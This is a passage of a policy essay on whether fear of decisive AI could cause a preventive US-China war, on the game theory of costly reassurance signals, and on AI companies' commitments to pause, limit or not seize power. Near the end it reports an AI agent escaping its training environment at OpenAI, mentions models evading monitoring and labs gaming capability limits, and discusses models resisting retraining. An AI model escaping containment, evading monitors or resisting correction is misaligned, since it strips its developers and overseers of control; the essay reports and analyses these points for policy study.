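| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% | It wouldn't trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | It would fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
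| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% | Most voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about AI dominance | Hawks may prevail, or Washington may think China is bluffing |

Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that threats or attacks will slow AI down, which is unrelated to the 25 per cent in the first example. The same odds also imply, though Delaney doesn't say so, a 42 per cent chance that China acts and a 17 per cent chance that it acts and the United States refuses to back down. His definition of acting includes cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other, so the 17 per cent isn't the probability of war. The odds are also one person's guesses, and the premises aren't fully independent because, as he notes, China is less likely to act if it expects a strong American response.

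Burdette and his colleagues are much less worried. RAND's summary of their 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, includes two ways a shift in power could lead to war. A state that gains a large advantage from AI may see new opportunities for aggression, and a state that fears a rival's gains may attack to prevent them. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms.

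There are several reasons to doubt that fear of a rival's AI would lead to an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. A reader of an earlier essay by Delaney predicted that even superintelligence would mostly look like a commercial product, and that its military uses would arrive so slowly that other governments would never see a reason to attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that modern armies adapt quickly to one another, so even a perfect intelligence would win few easy victories. Leaders who believe this have little reason to start a preventive war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications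 of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims about AI's effect on deterrence, and treats *Superintelligence Strategy* as a leading example.

Rendall and colleagues still don't rule out war. They think a government might risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. The United States took that risk over a change in the balance of power in the Cuban missile crisis.

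Burdette and Demelash also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. Based on the formula, one possible reason is that a country that already has AGI may lose less by fighting, which lowers its threshold for attacking. If so, a country that is behind has to worry about what the leader will do to stop it from catching up, as well as how the leader will use its AI later. A promise of restraint that didn't cover attacks on other countries' AI projects would leave out the more likely danger.

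### Riding out the transition

In Kreps and colleagues' collection for RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller identifies three ways a country can avert a preventive attack: make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies mainly on making attacks fail. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. They model this on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave later leaders as many options as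 possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's related proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", puts more emphasis on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and protect its data centres, watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike.

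Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr therefore recommend the protection that Hendrycks and Khoja discourage. In the example, if protecting the leader's data centres halves an attack's chance of success, the threshold rises from 20 to 40 per cent. But the rival may also become more confident that the leader will reach a decisive advantage. If its second belief rises from 0.6 to 0.8, its estimate of the chance that it will be overpowered rises from 25 to 34 per cent. That is still below the new threshold, so the protection prevents the attack but makes the rival more afraid, which may lead it to race harder or build more warheads.

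Resilience would reassure the weaker country more if that country had it too. If China is confident that its nuclear forces and networks would survive an attack, it has less to fear from American AI, which weakens the first belief. But few American politicians would want to help China become more resilient, and a strategy that protects only the United States does nothing about China's reasons for fear.

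Mazarr thinks the danger is smaller than Hendrycks and his co-authors suppose. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with discoveries still needing testing and factories still needing time to make things. If he is wrong and AI's abilities jump suddenly, resilience that takes years to build may come too late. RAND's critique of MAIM, its article on six routes to war and its rideout proposal also aren't three independent sceptical opinions, because Mueller helped write all of them.

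### What Chinese and American officials seem to expect

All these estimates depend on what a few leaders believe, and there is little direct evidence of their beliefs. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most reports on official thinking in China agree that its experts do not see a moment of grave strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney believes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

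Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts understand the stakes, and that we should assume their Chinese counterparts do too. The claim about China is an assumption. The officers Rong and Hu warned of an "AGI surprise strike", which shows that the fear exists within the Chinese military, but not that the leadership shares it.

More is on the public record in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Such statements show a desire to win, but not what Washington would do if it thought China was about to win.

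The best available reading is that neither government is close to the point of attacking, mainly because neither expects a sudden and decisive advantage soon. This reading rests largely on second-hand accounts. Mazarr's account is from February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do to the world's software. He accepts that official views could change if leaders came to see a single, profound threshold ahead.

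Leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to consider a preventive attack, so explaining the technology to them could make war more likely, a dilemma the newsletter Import AI drew from RAND's work. Keeping them ignorant is also risky because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, officials who dismiss superintelligence will also underestimate the risk of losing control of it. In the example, if better information raises the rival's first belief from 0.6 to 0.9, its estimated chance of being overpowered rises from 25 to 38 per cent. To bring that below 20 per cent, the side leading in AI would have to lower the rival's third belief from 0.7 to 0.37. A side that plans to be open about what its AI can do therefore has reason to start building trust beforehand.

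## Which signals can reassure a rival

A country that leads in AI can convince rivals of its restraint only by doing something that a country planning conquest wouldn't do. International relations scholars have studied what makes such an action convincing, mostly with weapons and treaties in mind. Some methods that work between ordinary rivals fail when one side expects to dominate the other.

### A first step of the right size

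Andrew Kydd, whose model Yoder and Haynes tested, set out the standard theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book. In his account, a signal works when a trustworthy actor will run a risk for the sake of cooperation and an untrustworthy one won't. His model has two countries that deal with each other twice, and one round may matter more than the other. Each country knows whether it is trustworthy itself but not whether the other is. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the model with these payoffs:

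| Outcome for one country | If it is trustworthy | If it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats a cooperative partner | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and its partner cheats | −1 | −1 |

Both kinds of country lose equally if the partner cheats them, but only the untrustworthy kind gives up a profit by not cheating.

The trust threshold here is 50 per cent. Suppose two trustworthy countries each see only a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round, neither would cooperate. With two rounds, they may be able to cooperate, depending on *a*, the importance of the first round relative to the second.

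When only trustworthy countries cooperate in the first round, a country that cooperates has a one in three chance of gaining 2*a* now and 2 later, and a two in three chance of losing *a*. Its expected payoff is 2/3 whatever *a* is. Cheating in the first round has an expected payoff of *a*/3, because it rules out cooperation in the second. A trustworthy country therefore cooperates as long as *a* is below 2.

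If an untrustworthy country cheats at once, it gets 2*a*/3 on average. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it gets 2/3 − *a*/3, because it can cheat a trusting partner in the second round. So it prefers to cheat at once only if *a* is above 2/3. When *a* is between 2/3 and 2, therefore, two trustworthy countries recognise each other in the first round and cooperate in the second.

The same calculation for other levels of trust shows how the acceptable range changes:

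| Chance that the other side is trustworthy | Least the first round can matter | Most it can matter |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

The range of gestures that can reassure a rival never disappears, which is why Kydd concluded that peaceful states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But at 1 per cent trust, a government would have to judge the importance of its gesture to within about 2 per cent, and nobody can judge diplomatic gestures that precisely.

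### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985 to 1991. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, over twice as many as the United States. In 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989.

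These steps fit the theory well. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks, but one that only wanted to be safe could give them up because it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. President Reagan, who had once called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", said in Moscow in 1988 that he had been talking about another era.

The concessions may not have created the trust. Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, argue that Gorbachev accepted the treaty's strict inspections because he already expected Reagan to be trustworthy. Some political scientists think Soviet reforms at home came first and mattered just as much. Releasing the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 didn't expose the Soviet Union to attack, so Gorbachev could do it before he trusted anyone in Washington. Scholars also disagree about how far the trust went. *The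 End of the Cold War*, a chapter on the same concessions, examines whether the two governments became confident of each other's good intentions or remained uncertain.

Because his country was getting weaker, Gorbachev also had an advantage that a leader in AI would lack. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that other states worry less about a declining state's future aims because they will become less vulnerable to it. A country approaching decisive AI has to convince rivals who expect to become much more vulnerable to it.

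### What happened when students played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and gave each either peaceful or hostile payoffs. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In the second of two rounds, a peaceful player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner, and a hostile player earned the reverse. The first round was worth from one fifth as much as the second to twice as much. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done and could earn 50 cents by guessing the partner's type. Each session repeated the game 24 to 43 times with new pairs.

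Riskier gestures carried more information, as Kydd predicted. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round mattered a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it mattered twice as much.

Players cooperated much less than the theory predicted. In 14 of the experiment's 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two peaceful players should always have cooperated in the second round, according to the theory. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the share of peaceful pairs that did so peaked at just over 40 per cent, when the first round mattered 0.6 times as much as the second. Even at the highest level of trust, no more than 54 per cent of peaceful pairs cooperated in the second round. At the lowest level, 60 to 80 per cent did not, even with moderate stakes.

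Peaceful players earned less by being cautious. In one high-trust version of the game, a peaceful player who began by cooperating could expect to earn 91 cents, against 65 cents for one who began by defecting. Yet when cooperating was the better choice, peaceful players defected 43 per cent of the time. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait only some people have. If leaders differ in the same way, a gesture that reassures one Chinese or American president might not reassure the next.

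Officials may reason better about such games than students do, which would bring them closer to Kydd's predictions, but unlike the students, they don't get forty attempts.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes costly signals by when the sender pays and whether the amount depends on what it does later:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does it depend on later behaviour? | Example |
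|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises never to use AI to overthrow a foreign government, and would lose allies' trust by doing so |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A government spends $1 billion on research into making AI models respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, often in stages | No | It signs a binding contract to give an international AI safety institute $1 billion a year |
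| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | It deposits $100 billion with a neutral country and forfeits the money if it attacks |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected how the members judged a country's resolve.

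However, showing that one is willing to fight is easier than showing that one isn't. A vow to defend an ally harms a leader only if the leader backs down, and a leader who means it won't. Yoder argues that countries seldom have a similarly harmless way to show peaceful intentions. A country that gives up weapons to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against every other.

Voters are also less useful for making assurances credible than for making threats credible. They may punish a president who backs down from a threat, but if they dislike the rival, they have little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment with a more encouraging result. Allies might punish a leader who breaks a promise, but only if the leader's country needs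 them and they have other partners to turn to.

It can also be hard to tell what a signal is about. Yoder cites China's claims in the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States would mind some of these aims much more than others, so China has reason to stress the harmless ones whatever its real purpose. AI systems that analyse data from ocean sensors raise the same problem, because a country could use them to track submarines while claiming to study fish.

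### When the leader expects to dominate

Patell and Guest put Quek's four costs into a set of simple games about decisive AI. Each game has three steps:

1. Chance makes the leading country either restrained or aggressive. The leader knows which it is, but the rival knows only the odds. The leader then chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
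3. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival.

Suppose that an aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominance and a restrained one nothing. As in the earlier example of preventive attack, war costs each side 10 and the rival loses 50 if the leader dominates it. When the leader ties its hands with a penalty of *m* for breaking its promise, the payoffs are:

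| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival starts a war | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| The leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The leader dominates the rival | −*m* | 100 − *m* | −50 |

If the penalty is 100 or more, even an aggressive leader keeps its promise, and the rival has no reason to attack. An aggressive leader facing a penalty of 99 breaks the promise and gains 1. In general, tying hands protects the rival from an aggressive leader only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of dominance.

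The rival never learns which kind of leader it is facing, because aggressive and restrained leaders make the same promise. An aggressive leader that refused to promise would reveal itself and lose 10 in the war that followed, while promising gets it at least 0. The rival's safety therefore depends entirely on the penalty for breaking the promise.

Sunk costs don't penalize the leader for dominating its rival, so they could reassure the rival only by revealing the leader's type, which they can't do. A restrained leader will spend up to 10 to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. An aggressive leader will spend up to 110, because peace saves it 10 and gives it a chance to take 100. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them whether or not it dominates the rival.

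In Kydd's model, a gesture can reassure a rival because an untrustworthy country is less willing to make it, since it would have to pass up a good chance to cheat in the first round. The prospect of decisive AI reverses this condition, because a country on its way there gives up very little by waiting. By Kydd's logic, if the rival thought there was a one in three chance that the leader was trustworthy, the first step would have to matter at least two thirds as much as dominance, and it is hard to think of a gesture that large.

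Reducible costs work like tying hands, and the leader must again stand to lose at least 100. Their advantage is that the leader would forfeit something tangible, so less depends on its reputation with voters or foreigners. But few governments have tried anything like this, and any government would find it hard to explain to taxpayers why the money was abroad.

### A case in which the signal does separate them

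Patell and Guest find one situation in which a promise reveals the leader's type. An aggressive leader may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival could build powerful AI of its own. If this fear is strong enough, an aggressive leader would rather fight a war now than make and keep a promise of restraint.

With the same numbers, suppose the penalty for breaking the promise is 120 and an aggressive leader counts holding back as a loss of 15. If it promises and then dominates, it gets 100 − 120 = −20. If it promises and holds back, it gets −15. If it refuses to promise and accepts a war, it gets −10, so it refuses. A restrained leader loses nothing by holding back, so it promises and gets 0. The rival can therefore tell the two apart by whether they make the promise.

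For this to happen, the penalty must be at least the gain from dominance plus the cost of war, or 110 here, and an aggressive leader must see holding back as at least as bad as a war. The case also isn't very comforting, because the rival still fights whenever the leader turns out to be aggressive, and the signal spares only a restrained leader from an undeserved war. This works with tying-hands and reducible-cost signals but not with sunk-cost or installment-cost signals, however frightened the aggressive leader is.

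### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

A penalty has to be large enough to deter the leader on the day it could break its promise, which may be years after it makes the promise. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of the American economy today. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be 0.3 per cent, and the government might readily give it up. The leader could avoid this by adding to the deposit as its economy grows, but it would have to keep adding even after it became powerful enough to refuse.

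Damage to a country's reputation could also matter less once the country no longer needs the states that would punish it. Patell and Guest think the damage would still matter somewhat, since a country might prefer outgrowing its rivals and being admired to ruling them as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough.

Power shifts also make good behaviour less informative, because a rising state has to behave well while others can still stop it. Yoder gives the example of China, which mostly worked within US-led institutions in the early 2000s. American observers couldn't tell whether China accepted those institutions or was avoiding trouble until it grew stronger, and the United States responded by competing while continuing to cooperate.

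According to Yoder, the worried side can oppose the rising state a little whatever that state does. The rising state then gains less by pretending, because good behaviour no longer brings complete acceptance. The worried side can also withdraw from some region and watch what the rising state does there when no one interferes. By the same logic, China should be able to learn more from how an AI leader treats countries too weak to resist it than from how that leader treats China.

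Even an honest signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest's *type shift* problem is that a restrained government may turn aggressive, either because new people take office or because the same people change as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held a decisive advantage, so a rival has no past cases to judge from. Under the condition given earlier, the rival will hold off only if it puts the chance of such a change at no more than *c*/*V*, which is 20 per cent in the example. A rival that is certain today's president is restrained will therefore still attack if it sees a 25 per cent chance that the next one won't be.

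Patell and Guest apply this condition to the tying-hands game, where it seems too strict. A penalty of 100 that deters a leader who was aggressive all along would also deter one who became aggressive later, unless that leader valued dominance at more than 100. Changes of leader weaken penalties less than they weaken signals that only reveal character, such as a long record of peaceful conduct. A country with frequent elections therefore has more reason to rely on penalties than on the reputation of its current leader.

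### If the advantage is uncertain, temporary or partial

The games assume that the leader is sure to get its advantage and can then dominate the rival at no risk. Patell and Guest don't think reality is likely to be so extreme, and changing these assumptions changes the results. The table below shows two of the results recalculated. A restrained leader would spend up to 10 in every row.

| The advantage | Most an aggressive leader would spend to look restrained | Penalty needed to make it keep its promise |
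|---|---|---|
| Certain and total | 110 | 100 |
| 36 per cent likely, but total if it comes | 46 | 100 |
| Certain, but so brief that dominance is worth only 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Certain, but using it has a 10 per cent chance of failing and costing the leader 500 | 50 | 40 |

Sunk costs still fail as a signal after every change, because an aggressive leader always has more to gain from looking restrained, though the difference gets smaller. It disappears only if a restrained leader also fears war much more than an aggressive one does. If the restrained leader would lose 60 from war, a payment of 50 would distinguish the two in the second row, because the aggressive leader would pay at most 46. When the advantage is certain, the aggressive leader would pay up to 110, so a restrained leader would have to lose more than that from war.

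Uncertainty about whether the advantage will arrive doesn't reduce the penalty needed, because the leader decides whether to break its promise after learning whether the advantage has arrived. The uncertainty does make the rival more willing to wait, as in the earlier example of preventive attack. If the advantage has a 36 per cent chance of arriving, the rival will wait as long as it puts the chance of aggression below 56 per cent.

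In Patell and Guest's games, all aggressive leaders also want dominance equally, so a penalty of 99 has no more effect than no penalty. Real rivals don't know how much a leader wants dominance. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader is aggressive, and that half of aggressive leaders would gain 40 from dominance and the other half 100. A penalty of 50 would stop the first half, which lowers the chance of being dominated from 30 to 15 per cent, below the rival's threshold of 20. So a penalty too small to stop every aggressive leader can still prevent a war, even if the advantage is certain.

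Changes of government are less dangerous to a rival when the advantage is temporary, because fewer governments will hold it. If each government has a 10 per cent chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one is aggressive is 19 per cent for two governments and 27 per cent for three. With four-year terms, a rival that could tolerate a 19 per cent risk but not a 27 per cent risk could accept an advantage that lasted eight years but not twelve. If the advantage were permanent, even a tiny chance per government would eventually add up to more risk than the rival could tolerate.

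A short lead helps only if the leader can't use it to do permanent damage. An aggressive government with a two-year lead could overthrow its rival in the first year and install a friendly regime, in which case dominance would still be worth 100. The short lead would also give it a reason to hurry. But if the lead is too short for that, the leader will need other countries again, and its reputation and deposits will keep much of their value.

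The pessimistic results depend most on the advantage being total. In the last row of the table, a 10 per cent chance of disaster cuts the penalty needed from 100 to 40. If the chance were 20 per cent, an aggressive leader would lose 20 on average by attacking, and the rival would be safe without any promise. Nuclear weapons that might survive an attack therefore protect a country against broken promises as well as invasion. As long as a disarming strike is not feasible, modest penalties could be enough.

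If power comes gradually, Kydd's method also becomes useful again, because each new ability gives the leader something worth exploiting, and rivals can learn from its restraint. If a government could already use AI to cripple a small neighbour's banks during a trade dispute but negotiates a settlement instead, it gives up a gain that an aggressive government would probably take. Its rivals could watch several such choices before the stakes became decisive. Yoder and Haynes tested only two rounds, so nobody knows whether more rounds would have led more of their peaceful players to cooperate.

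## Public commitments by AI companies

The first study to apply the theory of costly signals to AI labs was *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used the same four kinds of cost as Quek to compare how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their language models. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but it got little attention amid the frenzy over ChatGPT, released four months earlier. Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released a similar product. *Decoding Intentions* classed this delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic kept losing potential customers while it waited.

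Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to the comparison. Axios (2023) described the study as one source of the tension before the board dismissed him that November.

Anthropic's delay is evidence that it would give up money for caution, although a lab with too few chips or an unfinished product might also have waited. The delay didn't stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT or commit Anthropic to anything afterwards. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic similarly restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although it published a 244-page description of the model. Two months later, it released a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

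Before relying on a company's promise about the future, a rival needs to know whether outsiders could see it being broken, what the company would lose by breaking it, who can change it, and whether it would still bind a company whose AI gave it a decisive advantage. The law helps only a little. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so such a fine wouldn't trouble it. Losing the trust of staff, customers and governments would hurt it more.

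### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

A competitor that believed OpenAI's promise would have much less reason to hurry, because OpenAI would stop competing with it as it got close to AGI. However, OpenAI decides whether the competitor shares its values and how likely it is to succeed. If OpenAI's managers privately put the chance at 60 per cent but say 45, nobody outside can show that they broke the promise. The promise also doesn't cover projects that OpenAI considers unsafe, and it would probably consider a Chinese project unsafe. Anthropic calls itself safety-conscious,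 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, but OpenAI has never announced that the condition was met.

It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company, lists it among the commitments that survived the October 2025 restructuring. Under the restructuring settlement, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might undermine their oversight.

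*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, omits the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside for a safer project. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. On 27 April, however, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the Charter's text had not changed, though he was tracing a different clause in a history of OpenAI's contracts (Willison, 2026). OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

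### Offers to slow down or pause

Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. Roytburg thought this undercut the industry's usual argument that it is in a race it can't escape. OpenAI later said that it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. If the pause hurt OpenAI as much as it says, it is better evidence than the speech that the company is willing to slow down. But a company also has selfish reasons to stop when it loses control of its software. And since Altman didn't say what would make OpenAI slow down again, or for how long, it is hard to say what would break his promise.

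At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, a condition that outsiders could not check.

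A lab that offers to pause if all the others do gives up nothing until they accept, so a lab with no intention of stopping can make the same offer. Such offers become more useful if labs can check on one another. In the earlier assurance game where misplaced trust was catastrophic, a player lost 9 by trusting a rival that cheated, and needed to be 90 per cent sure its rival would cooperate. If the player could detect cheating early and resume work after losing only 0.5, it would need to be only 33 per cent sure. Each additional lab also makes agreement harder. If each of five labs has an independent 80 per cent chance of joining a pause, the chance that all five join is only about a third.

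Anthropic once went further and promised to stop by itself, committing in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* described the new position as racing rivals rather than delaying risky AI. Kaplan's explanation is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, and a promise to stop alone is only worth making if the company will keep it when its rivals continue.

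Nine months later Anthropic did slow down by itself. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment first. He argues that this is a lot in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. Outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one, but Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Many employees would notice if a move that large hadn't happened, and some of them will eventually work for competitors.

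Anthropic made a smaller promise at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks this is absurdly little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to twelve weeks. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a first step, so its main use may be to show whether a lab can follow such a rule and let outsiders check that it does.

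### A limit without a number

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed something more ambitious. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles:

- Labs should agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.
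- A lab should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit.

Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind. They suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But they don't say where to set that limit, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't, so the agreement doesn't yet have terms that a lab could break.

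A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed basing limits on *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers usually train a model in two stages. The model first learns to predict a huge quantity of text. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage, and a lower score is better. It is closely related to another measure, loss.

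Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the idea but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit:

- It leaves out the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, with a score of 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
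- Labs could cheat. A developer can change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- If a limit covered only the first stage, labs would put more effort into the second. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to make models misbehave, and says that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

He would also track how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. His objections are strong, because a limit that labs can quietly get around would penalise the honest ones. But more measurements also give labs more to argue about, and neither company has yet named a level at which it would stop.

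These proposals are meant to keep people in control of AI, but a company could obey every limit and still help its government dominate other countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies in democracies to coordinate first, and their governments to then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He writes that his plan would allow more time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. A Chinese official might be glad that the Americans were being careful and still fear what they would do if they won.

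### Promises not to seize power

Two model specifications, the documents in which developers state how their AI should behave, deal more directly with that fear. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The January 2026 version has a short list of things Claude must never do, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Claude should also refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic". Anthropic's reason is that people seizing power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to obey them, and AI could make those people unnecessary. Whether power is legitimate depends on how someone gained it, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether they use it openly.

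The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out uses such as mass surveillance and undermining people's participation in civic life. It also ranks OpenAI's rules above customers' instructions, so it restricts customers more clearly than OpenAI. In *Our principles*, Altman promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". Earlier that month, he had compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that nobody should have the ring.

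Anyone can partly check these promises by asking a public model to help plan a coup, but a company that wanted to seize power would use an internal model. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company has specialised models that don't fully fit the document. A developer can also retrain a model to stop refusing a request, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

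If a company built a model that refused to help it seize power, and that it couldn't retrain, the model would hold the company to a promise not to do so, even if its AI gave it a decisive advantage. Responsible developers are unlikely to build such a model, because nobody could fix its values if they turned out to be wrong. Resistance to correction is what safety researchers fear most. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but forbids it to sabotage Anthropic's efforts to correct or retrain it. Anthropic could therefore still undo the promise by retraining Claude, and there are good reasons for it to keep that ability.

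The clauses still make misuse harder. Managers planning to seize power would need some employees to retrain the model and others to keep quiet about it, and staff can learn from the published text what to look for. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which is some evidence that it will accept losses to limit how others use its models, but limiting its own use would be harder.

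### Promises to share the profits

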